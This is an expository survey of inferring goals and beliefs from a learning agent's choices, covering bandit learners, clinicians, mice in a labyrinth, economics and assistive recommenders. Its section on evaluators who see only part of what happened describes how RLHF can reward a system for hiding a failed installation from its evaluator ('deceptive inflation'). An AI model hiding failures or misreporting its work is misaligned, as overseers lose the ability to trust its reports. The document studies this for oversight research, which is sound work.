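| 100 | −1 | 0.12 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.40 |
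| 300 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | +1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 30,000 | +1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

After 300 choices, the learner's past mistakes have lowered the observed share by 0.38, while chance would typically move it by about 0.02, so nearly all of the observer's error comes from those mistakes.

The table also shows that this method doesn't track the learner's belief. After 200 choices, the learner thinks the options are equal, while the observer's estimate is still −0.40. After 300, the learner is exactly right, while the observer thinks the options are equal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the first part of the error as the error in predicting the learner's estimate, but in their proof it is the distance from the average of the learner's past probabilities, which can be far from the learner's current belief.

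The observer's average error provably tends to zero. If the learner's accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's grows at nearly the same rate. But the bound on the observer's error becomes weak when the learner rarely picks one of the options, because it divides by the smallest choice probability. With c at 2 and a gap of 3, that probability is about 0.0025, so the bound is 400 times what the error in the shares alone would give. The bound also excludes the rounds before the learner has tried every option, which could take a long time if there are many options.

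The method never uses the rewards or any evidence about them. It estimates the belief the learner settles on, and treats this as an estimate of the true reward by assuming that beliefs converge to the truth. If the learner gave up on a good restaurant after one bad meal, the observer would wrongly conclude that the food there is bad. An observer who assumes the wrong consistency, c, will also get the scale of the rewards wrong. If c is 2 but the observer assumes 4, every estimated reward gap will be half its true size.

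Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two conjectures open, both about softmax learners. They measure the observer's error as the difference between the choice probabilities implied by its estimate and those implied by the true reward. The first conjecture is that some method can keep the total error over T rounds with K options to at most a constant times c√(KT). The second is a similar bound for tasks in which actions affect later situations. A proof of either would also guarantee that the observer finds good actions. The proposed bounds don't get worse when the learner picks one of the options very rarely, unlike the bound for the averaging method.

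### Using the whole record or only the end

The averaging method counts early and late choices equally, even though the early ones reflect worse beliefs. An observer can do better by modelling how the early choices came about or by ignoring them.

*IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applies the modelling approach to learners that update in batches. It assumes that the learner uses a known UCB or Thompson sampling rule and that rewards are a weighted sum of features. Each choice then gives an inequality that the true weights should satisfy. For example, if a UCB learner has tried A 99 times and B 24 times, then with typical settings it adds a margin of 0.1 to its reward estimate for A and 0.2 to its estimate for B. If it now picks A, its estimate for A must be at least 0.1 higher than its estimate for B.

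The learner's estimates depend on rewards that the observer never saw. Xu and colleagues replace each missing reward with its expected value under the unknown true weights. In the example, this turns the inequality into

0.99 × (true reward of A) + 0.1 ≥ 0.96 × (true reward of B) + 0.2

where 0.99 and 0.96 allow for the learner's initial caution about small samples. The method then looks for the smallest weights that satisfy all such inequalities, which is a standard problem called a quadratic programme. Replacing rewards with their averages makes the calculation fast, but it ignores luck. If B paid badly at first by chance and the learner avoided it for that reason, the method will attribute the avoidance to B's true reward.

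To test the recovered weights, Xu and colleagues ran the learner again on rewards generated from those weights and counted how often it made the same choices as on the true rewards. In simulations with a UCB learner and no reward noise, the choices agreed 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for a standard Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning and 80.5 percent for Bayesian ICB. Their method took about 7 seconds to fit, and Bayesian ICB took 86. The comparison disadvantages Bayesian ICB, which assumes that the learner updates after every choice and had to be fitted to a sample of the data.

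When the observer had only the first half of the record, agreement fell to 84.2 percent for the new method and to 75.2 percent for standard inverse reinforcement learning. The early choices are therefore quite informative to an observer who models the learning correctly, and much less so to one who treats the learner as an expert.

Suffix imitation, a method from Kong and colleagues, discards an initial stretch of the record and finds the weights that best reproduce the remaining choices. The observer doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, but the method requires the learner to pick the best option more than half the time in every context after the initial stretch.

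Discarding more of the learner's early choices leaves a record with a lower rate of mistakes, but also less data. If the learner still picks wrongly up to 40 percent of the time, the bound on the observer's loss is five times what it would be with perfect choices, compared with 1.25 times at 10 percent. In simulations with 50 features and 200 options, the observer's error was lowest when it discarded an intermediate number of choices, and high when it discarded none or almost all of them. Kong and colleagues suggest discarding the first N^0.9 of N choices, which is about 4,000 out of 10,000.

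With the best cut-off, the observer estimated the direction of the weights about as accurately as the learner did, although the learner had seen every reward. The researchers found that cut-off by trying many and comparing the results with the true weights, which a real observer wouldn't have. Their N^0.9 rule did worse at first but came close to the best cut-off as the record grew. They also prove that the observer's expected loss per choice falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, the same rate as a typical learner's. The proof requires a minimum gap between the best option and the next best in every context, which the randomly generated contexts in their simulations don't guarantee.

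This success is consistent with the finding that a no-regret learner reveals only its best action, because the options in these simulations change every round. The observer sees the best action in thousands of different contexts and can work out how the learner trades one feature against another. With a fixed set of options, the late choices would show only the favourite. Even with varying options, the overall scale of the weights remains unknown. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of weights may explain the behaviour equally well, so their conclusion that the reward function is entirely recoverable from such records is too strong.

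Suffix imitation suits an observer who wants a good policy and has a long record. It does not help policy-makers who want to know whether a guideline changed clinical practice, because the early choices it discards may include that change. Kong and colleagues contrast their aim with reconstructing how a learner's behaviour evolved, for which the early choices are the main evidence. Those choices are also the main evidence when Petriconi and colleagues recover the gaps that the learner believes in. A clinician's mistaken belief about a blood test in the first year adds noise to an estimate of the true reward, but an observer studying the clinician's beliefs would want to recover it.

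## Can a change of belief be told apart from a change of goal?

An agent's choices can change because it has learned more about what is rewarding or because its goals have changed. A viewer who moves from comedies to thrillers, for example, may have discovered that thrillers are better than expected, or may have tired of comedies. Most methods described so far treat the true reward as fixed, so they attribute any change in the agent's choices to learning.

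Choices often reveal only a combination of the two. Suppose a clinician favours patients with a high reading on a blood test, in the belief that these patients gain more years of life from a transplant. Then

weight on the test = value of an extra year × believed extra years per point on the test

A clinician who values a year at 2 and believes that each point adds 0.5 years gives each point a weight of 1. So does a clinician who values a year at 1 and believes that each point adds a full year. The two will make the same choices between any two patients. If the first clinician's weight later rises to 2, she may now believe that each point adds a full year, or she may now value a year at 4.

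Having several features helps distinguish a change of belief from a change of goal if the clinician has only one goal. A change in the value of a year would multiply every weight by the same amount, so if the weight on one test rises while the others stay the same, at least one belief must have changed. If all the weights double, the clinician may care more about survival or may be choosing more consistently. This reasoning fails with two or more goals, such as survival and fairness, because each feature may serve a different goal.

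### One kind of model, three readings

Three methods for studying changing behaviour use much the same model but differ in what its weights represent. In all three, the weights determine the probability of each choice, and at every step a weight equals its previous value plus a small random change.

| Model | What the weights apply to | What a change in the weights means to its developers |
|---|---|---|
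| Nonparametric ICB | Features of patients and organs | A change in beliefs about reward |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | Maps of rewarding places in a maze | A change in goals |
| PsyTrack | A stimulus and recent events | A change in decision strategy |

Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, developed PsyTrack for experiments in which an animal or a person judges a stimulus on each trial, and applied it to mice, rats and humans. PsyTrack estimates the weight of each influence on a subject's choices, and how quickly that weight changes between trials and between sessions. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* uses it to explain each subject's left or right choices in terms of the current stimulus, the side the subject chose on the previous trial, and the side that was correct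 on that previous trial.

"Strategy" is the most cautious of the three readings. If the weight on the stimulus rises, the animal is relying on the stimulus more. PsyTrack's weights are the same whether the animal has learned what the stimulus predicts or is thirstier and taking more care to earn its water.

### Mice in a labyrinth

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) interprets changes in behaviour as changes of goal. It uses Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of mice moving freely in the dark through a labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were short of water and could drink from a water port at one of the end points. Another ten had unlimited water and no water port in the labyrinth. Over seven hours, each mouse made more than a hundred trips from its home port.

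The model represents the mouse's goals by a few maps, each of which gives every place in the labyrinth a value. The maps stay fixed but their weights drift:

reward of a place at time t = (weight of map 1 at t) × (its value on map 1) + (weight of map 2 at t) × (its value on map 2) + …

The mouse chooses moves using a softmax over their long-run values. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights. It can't determine their scales separately, because doubling a map and halving its weight leaves their product unchanged.

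For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 similar trips and tested it on another 40. Two maps were enough, one with a high value at the water port and the other with a high value at home. The water port was the most rewarding place at the start of a trip, and home overtook it after about six seconds. The other group also had a home map, and its second map, "explore", gave many places in the labyrinth a positive value and home a very low one. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out trips far better than two methods with a fixed reward.

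Better prediction is good evidence that something changed during a trip, but not that the mouse's goal changed. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the fall in the water weight to satiation and fatigue, but a mouse is unlikely to tire in six seconds. The port also released water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk might leave either because it was less thirsty or because it expected the port to be empty. In the second case, its belief about the port would have changed, but it could still want water as much as before.

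The explore map could also reflect the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. An uncertain agent will visit new places to find out what is there, just as Thompson sampling tries unfamiliar options. The model does not include uncertainty, so it can only represent such visits as a liking for the places themselves.

Ashwood and colleagues selected trips by grouping similar ones together, which happened to exclude roughly the first 25 by each mouse. They welcomed this because they were not trying to study learning. By the later trips the mice probably knew where the water was, so interpreting the fitted weights as goals is more plausible than it would have been for the early trips. But the support for that interpretation comes from what the researchers knew about the experiment, not from the weights themselves.

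They also suggest applying their method to the liver transplant records that Hüyük and colleagues analysed, to recover the goals of policy-makers or clinicians. The rising weights on blood tests, which Hüyük and colleagues interpreted as changing beliefs, would then count as changing goals.

### Rewards that depend on the past

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a model called SWIRL to the same thirsty mice. It divides behaviour into modes, each with its own reward function, and lets the chance of switching modes depend on where the mouse is. The reward can also depend on where the mouse has just been. This let them use 238 stretches of 500 steps each, whereas earlier work used selected trips of about 20 steps.

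Ke and colleagues' best fit had three modes, which they named water, home and explore. In the explore mode, the inferred reward for arriving at the water port was 0.7. For a mouse already there, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. They point out that this makes sense because the port refills only every 90 seconds.

Their explanation works at least as well if it is read as describing the mouse's beliefs. A mouse whose desire for water stayed the same would also leave a port it had just emptied, because it would expect no more water there. In general, a reward that depends on the past can stand in for a belief, because a belief is a summary of what the agent has experienced. A model whose reward depends on enough of the past can reproduce the behaviour of any agent with fixed goals and changing beliefs.

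Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally for whichever reward function was active, because the mice had learned direct routes to the water within the first hour. But the model predicted behaviour even better when the reward depended on the last three or four places instead of two, and they suggest this may be because the mice did not know the whole labyrinth. This explanation is about what the mice knew, but the model represents it as part of the reward. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) replaces the fixed number of recent places with a recurrent network that carries forward a running summary of the past.

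We also can't tell a change of goal from a change of belief by how suddenly behaviour changes. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports that changes in animals' goals fit a step better than a smooth drift. But beliefs can also change in a step, for example when a mouse reaches the port and finds it dry.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the difficulty is not specific to any one model. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's reasoning ability, biases and false beliefs. They ask whether an observer who knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation could work out its reward function.

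It isn't, because every reward function fits. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The diner who always orders the fish might be any of the following:

- someone who likes fish best and picks what they like best
- someone who likes fish least and picks what they like least
- someone who likes everything equally and orders fish out of habit

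Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the habit explanation, which is among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any correct explanation also produces that behaviour once a few bits are added to apply the planner to the reward, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The habit explanation needs only those 1,000 bits and a few more to set every reward to zero.

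The explanation with the opposite reward is also about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner. A preference for short programs therefore gives little reason to think the diner likes fish.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer, because it has to record how far each choice departs from what the person wants. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include the size of each such effect.

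The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The planner includes the agent's beliefs, so the argument applies to beliefs too. It also applies to agents that learn, if the description of each situation includes everything that has happened so far. An observer who assumes nothing about how an agent turns goals and beliefs into choices therefore can't tell its goals from its beliefs, no matter how long the record is or how varied the situations are.

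The argument does not rule out inferring beliefs once the observer has made such an assumption. Bayesian ICB assumes that the learner prefers higher rewards, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses with a known consistency. These assumptions exclude the diner who picks what they like least and the one who acts from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't derive such assumptions from behaviour alone.

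The argument also doesn't affect prediction, since all the competing explanations predict the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that if the purpose is only to imitate an agent, the inferred preferences don't have to match its real ones. But the real preferences matter a great deal to someone who wants to help the agent. If a helper assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible.

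The two clinicians at the start of this section are easier to tell apart than the three diners, who would behave identically in every experiment. The clinicians choose alike now, but would choose differently if both learned that each point on the test adds 0.8 years. The first clinician's weight would rise from 1 to 1.6, and the second's would fall to 0.8. An observer who assumes that they multiply value by belief can therefore tell them apart with the right experiment.

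Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. An observer could adopt a small set of these assumptions and infer the rest from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a practical version, in which researchers first watch people do tasks with known rewards. In one such study, the researchers estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. The approach works if people plan the same way when the researchers don't know the rewards.

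### The same problem in economics

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), economists and machine learning researchers have arrived at similar mathematics and face the same problem, that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game to illustrate how preferences and expectations get mixed up. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another player. If the other player accepts, they divide it that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

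Manski considers two kinds of proposer. One cares only about their own payoff, while the other tries to maximise the product of the two players' payoffs, which is a strong form of fairness. Each may hold one of three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept. The table applies his results to a sum of $10.

| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Offer by a selfish proposer | Offer by a fair proposer |
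|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $2.50 | $5 |
| Equals the offer divided by what the proposer keeps, up to 100% for half | $5 | $5 |
| Rises steadily from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six offer exactly half. Two of these four are selfish and offer half because they expect the other player to refuse a much lower offer.

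Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities, so only their preferences remain to be inferred. Manski finds this assumption implausible in many cases, because people, like economists, have to learn the probabilities from limited evidence, and economists often disagree about them.

A wrong assumption about beliefs can badly distort the inferred goals, a general conclusion Manski also reached in earlier work on schooling choices. Suppose university raises the lifetime earnings of strong students by $200,000 and of weak students by $50,000, but all of them expect the average gain of $125,000. If the groups are otherwise alike, they will enrol at the same rate. An economist who assumes that each group knows its own gain will find that a $150,000 difference in gains had no effect on enrolment, and may conclude that students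 don't care about money.

Other economists estimate beliefs and true quality together. Erdem and Keane (1996) studied households that learn about brands of laundry detergent from use and advertising. Crawford and Shum (2005) studied patients and doctors in Italy who learn which anti-ulcer drug works best for each patient. In both models, people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The researchers saw the purchases or prescriptions but not what people experienced, so they averaged over many simulated experiences. Bayesian ICB later handled missing rewards in a similar way.

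These models use buyers' choices throughout the course of learning. New buyers' choices depend on their initial beliefs, while experienced buyers' choices depend more on the product's true quality. How quickly choices change shows how much buyers learn from each use. But the researchers must specify in advance how tastes can change, if at all. A household that buys one detergent more and more often may have learned that it cleans well, or may just have got into the habit of buying it.

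### Evidence that can separate them

Records of the agent's rewards can help tell a change of belief from a change of goal, because beliefs should change after surprising outcomes and in the direction of the surprise. For example, if patients with high readings on a test keep doing better than a clinician expected, the clinician should give the test more weight. A change of goal need not follow this pattern. This inference assumes that the observer has recorded the outcomes that matter to the agent, and that those outcomes don't change its goals.

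The thirsty mice violate the second assumption, since a drink both reduces their thirst and empties the port. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving a mouse water before it enters the labyrinth, so that it is less thirsty but has learned nothing about the port. The experimenter could also let a mouse find the port empty, so that it learns about the port but stays thirsty.

Sometimes the observer already knows the goal. Rawat and Rust give the example of tennis players, who are trying to win, so where they choose to serve can reveal their beliefs. The observer still has to assume that the players choose well given what they believe.

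Manski recommends asking people what they expect. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked survey respondents for the probability of events such as losing their job or being a victim of crime. If a clinician with a weight of 1 reports that each point on the test adds 0.5 years, the value of a year must be 2. The calculation assumes that people report their beliefs accurately and act on them. Some people have no precise probability in mind, so Manski suggests letting them give a range. Surveys don't work for mice or for decisions that clinicians made twenty years ago.

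New information is useful when the observer knows when the agent received it, as when the two clinicians learn that the true effect is 0.8 years. The observer has to assume that the agent believes the information and that it does not change the agent's goals or incentives. A published research finding may meet these assumptions, but a compulsory guideline does not, because clinicians may follow it without changing their minds. This is one reason the liver weights are hard to interpret. With language models, researchers can train a belief into the model directly.

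Experimenters can't give a mouse verbal instructions, but they can change its task. Roy and colleagues found that animals' weights adapted rapidly when the statistics of the task changed. If one side becomes correct more often while the reward for a correct answer stays the same, a mouse has a reason to change its expectations but no obvious reason to value the reward differently. A quick shift towards that side is therefore better evidence of a change in belief than a slow drift with no known cause.

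An observer can also watch the agent in other environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies agents whose behaviour is optimal under more than one reward function. Seeing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can show which reward function the agent is optimising, but an agent with false beliefs may not behave optimally in any of them.

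An observer can sometimes choose an environment in which the unknown belief doesn't affect behaviour. Economists do this with the dictator game, in which the second player can't refuse the offer. Manski's selfish proposers would offer nothing in this game and his fair ones would still offer half, whatever they had believed about refusals. To apply what this shows about their goals to the original game, the observer has to assume that people care about fairness equally in both games. The proposers must also believe that the other player can't refuse.

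## What happens when an assistant mistakes a person's beliefs for preferences?

A new user of a film service watches one thriller, finds it dull, and spends the next month on comedies, although they would enjoy most thrillers more. A recommender that treats that month's choices as settled taste will offer more comedies, so the viewer gets no evidence that would correct the mistake. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a vicious circle, in which biased recommendations bias what the user learns and the user's choices then bias the next recommendations. Even if the recommender offers a good thriller, the viewer may turn it down, and the recommender will treat the refusal as further evidence against thrillers. This error can keep growing as the record gets longer, whereas random noise in the viewer's choices would average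 out.

The observers described so far only watched. An assistant also affects what the person experiences, and therefore what the person learns.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study an assistant that helps a person with a bandit problem. (This is a different Chan from the one who studied decisions about donor livers.) Each round has three steps:

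1. The person asks for an option, based on what the pair has tried so far and what each try paid.
2. The assistant sees the request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which option the assistant picked and receives the reward.

The assistant sees only the person's requests and its own past choices, never a reward. It aims to keep the person's regret low.

The assistant's task is easy if the person already knows the rewards. Suppose they randomly request the better of two options 70 percent of the time and the worse one 30 percent of the time. The assistant can pick whichever option the person has requested more often. It will make some early mistakes, but if the options' average rewards differ by 1, its expected regret will stay below about 12 however long the pair continues. Someone learning about a bandit alone can't avoid expected regret that grows at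 least logarithmically over time.

The same assistant can fail with a person who is still learning. A person who always asks for the option with the highest average so far may give up on the best one too early, like the diner who had one bad meal at the better restaurant. The assistant then stops picking it too. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can stay stuck on a worse option forever, so its average regret per round does not tend to zero.

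The assistant can prevent this by trying every option on a schedule, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise picking the option the person has requested most. The person only has to request the option with the best average reward so far more often than any other. The scheduled trials make the person's averages accurate, so the person comes to request the best option most often, and the average regret per round tends to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this result shows the assistant can help the person, but not that it can recover the reward function.

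### The cost of a wrong assumption

Chan and colleagues tested assistants on simulated people, with four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise nothing. The assistants were neural networks, each trained by reinforcement learning to help simulated people who chose in one particular way. The table shows how much each assistant changed the person's total reward, compared with no help.

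| How the person chooses | Assistant trained for this kind of person | Assistant trained for someone who knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average so far, with 10 percent random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a reward, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, which favours uncertain options | +2.43 | +1.28 |
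| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that treated the learner as fully informed was worse than no assistant in four of the five cases. Even with an assistant that modelled it correctly, the Gittins learner did slightly worse than it did alone. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since the assistant could have avoided the loss by carrying out every request.

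Assuming that learners already knew the rewards also distorted estimates of those rewards. The researchers compared how plausible an observer found the true rewards before and after seeing five choices. For three of the five strategies, an observer who made this assumption ended up with a worse estimate than it started with.

An assistant that expected the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. One trained for Thompson sampling left the mostly greedy learner in the first row 2.18 worse off. But the assistant trained for that mostly greedy learner helped all of the first four learners. This is encouraging because nobody knows exactly which strategy a real person follows, though the experiments did not include any real people.

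### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

The learner in the second row follows win-stay, lose-shift, which is a poor strategy for someone working alone because they abandon even the best option after a single failure. With the right assistant, however, this learner's regret over 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

This is because the assistant can infer every reward from this person's requests. After the assistant picks B, the reward was 1 if the person's next request is for B, and 0 if it is for anything else. The assistant can therefore apply the best available bandit method to the full record of rewards.

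Someone who remembers more of their past results reveals less about the latest one through their choices. Suppose their favourite option has succeeded nine times out of ten. After one more try, its record will be either ten or nine out of eleven. If it remains their favourite in both cases, they will ask for it again, and the assistant won't know whether the last try succeeded. Sticking with a favourite after one bad result is sensible for a person choosing alone, but it hides that result from the assistant.

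Chan and colleagues make this precise using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If there are N options, all equally likely to be the best, and the assistant is to pick a wrong one with probability at most f, then

information in the requests about the best option ≥ (1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits

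With 1,024 films and an error rate of 10 percent, the requests must carry at least 8 bits of information. In the simulations, assisted regret was lower when the first five requests carried more information about the best option (correlation −0.82). Agents with less random strategies tended to be easier to help.

Win-stay, lose-shift works so well here because the assistant can treat a request as information and then do something else. In another version, the assistant either picked an option itself or let the person's choice stand. The person's wasteful switches then reduced the actual reward, so the strategy was less useful. Trained assistants in this version typically began by trying options for the person, then let the person choose for a while, and finally picked the apparent favourite in the remaining rounds. Assistants trained for informed people skipped the initial trials.

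### Recommenders with less to go on

A film service usually learns only whether someone accepted a recommendation. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes that users accept anything that isn't clearly worse than another option, so an acceptance may reflect only curiosity. A refusal is more informative, but only once the user has enough experience to judge. For a typical user in the model, the number of recommendations needed to find the best option grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. If the service saw the rewards, the number would grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing the chance of error from 10 percent to 0.1 percent therefore takes about 100 times as many recommendations, instead of three times as many.

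Users who learn slowly make this harder. In the 2022 study, the recommender shows two items at a time and sees which one the user picks. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is near 0 for a user who learns efficiently and approaches 1/2 for one who barely improves. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be 100 for γ = 0, 1,000 for γ = 0.25 and 10,000 for γ = 0.5.

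Users can also trust a recommender too much. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) shows that if a recommender always suggests a choice, users start to follow it blindly and their choices stop reflecting what they know. The recommender learns much faster if it makes no suggestion when several options look about equally good.

### False beliefs and abandoned plans

People also make choices they would not endorse, either because they are wrong about the world or because they give in to temptation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences, beliefs and planning habits together. Their simulated person walks around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The method assigns a weight to each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which places are open,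 and attitudes to delay, based on how well the combination explains the route.

Hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay, can represent temptation. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 15. When a person is four steps from the doughnut shop and six from the café, the doughnut is worth 2 and the meal about 2.1, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, two steps from the café, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal 5. A person who doesn't foresee this change ends up eating a doughnut, while one who does may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

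In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two walks and took a detour to the café on a third. The model that accounted for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model that ignored temptation favoured doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent (margin of error 7 points) thought the walker preferred the café, so opinion may have been evenly divided. In another experiment, the noodle shop was closed, and 40 people explained the detour without being told what the walker knew. Many thought the walker had wanted noodles and had not known the shop was closed.

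Evans and colleagues had to specify the map, the possible biases and a range of values for each unknown in advance. They also judged the method by whether people agreed with it, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check it against.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, consider people who are wrong about how a device moves. They assume that a person's actions are nearly optimal for the physics the person has in mind, though not for the real physics. They first observe the person attempting tasks with known goals and find the imagined physics that best explains the attempts. When the person later presses a button, the assistant works out where the person expected the device to go and chooses the action that will actually take it there.

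In a test of this, 12 people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. They acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. With help, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, even though the assistant was replacing the actions they entered.

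The improvement doesn't prove that the players misunderstood the physics. Someone who understands the game but reacts slowly would make similar mistakes, and a spacecraft that responds more gently is probably easier to fly in any case. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

Their method also requires knowing the real physics and the goals of the training tasks, and it assumes that the person's imagined physics stays fixed. With only one training task, anything the person does could be explained by a belief that every button leads straight to the target. Using several tasks helps to rule this out. In a simulated grid where the person had mixed up the controls, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards, but it recovered accurate ones when it used the person's imagined controls.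 Estimating the rewards and the imagined controls together worked much less well, as one would expect, because goals and beliefs are generally hard to separate.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of a model's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the model to do well on those predictions. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the evaluators see only part of the behaviour. Evaluators can then rate only what they believe happened:

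apparent value = sum over possible events of (evaluator's probability of the event × value of the event)

Suppose, for example, that a system is installing software and the evaluator sees only a log. A failed installation is worth −4, hiding the failure makes it −5, and not trying is worth 0. A log with no message could mean that the system hid a failure or that it never tried. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system hid a failure, the silent log appears to be worth −0.5, and training will favour hiding the error over reporting it. At 90 percent, the silent log appears to be worth −4.5, so reporting the error is better.

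Lang and colleagues call this kind of behaviour deceptive inflation, because the system gets better ratings by making evaluators overestimate how well it did. Too much suspicion leads to a different fault, which they call overjustification. If an evaluator assumes that the system skipped any step it doesn't report, the system may learn to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any behaviour learned in training that is not truly the best must show at least one of these faults.

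Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps, but it is not always enough. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case did not determine which behaviour was best. For example, a log of a successful installation may look the same whether or not the system was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks these two possibilities are equally likely and values the log at 6, they could be worth 6 each, or 2 and 10.

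No one can write down an evaluator's probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs by a smaller set of features. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could count their approval as evidence in favour of grasping. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the evaluator can work in place of an exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can. They propose building such models from large AI systems but have not tested the idea.

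Evaluators' beliefs about what a system can do also matter. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people a video of a self-driving car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to choose between fast and cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. With 46 people in each group, those who saw the crash leaned more towards caution. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) makes the related point that people who compare unfinished behaviour are partly judging what they expect to happen next.

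In Dandekar and colleagues' simulations, training gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested when the evaluator had correct beliefs about how randomly the agent moved. An agent that moved at random half the time near a cliff scored −7.36 when the evaluator knew this, and −8.45 when the evaluator assumed it would move perfectly.

More recently, researchers have disagreed about how far to take this approach. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats the user's beliefs and goals as hidden quantities that the system has to estimate from text and clicks. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that models of evaluators' beliefs don't carry over to open-ended tasks, because someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand.

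### Explaining away real preferences

An assistant that allows for false beliefs can also mistake a person's preferences for false beliefs. If it is certain that a viewer would love thrillers, it can attribute every refusal to inexperience, and no number of refusals will change its estimate.

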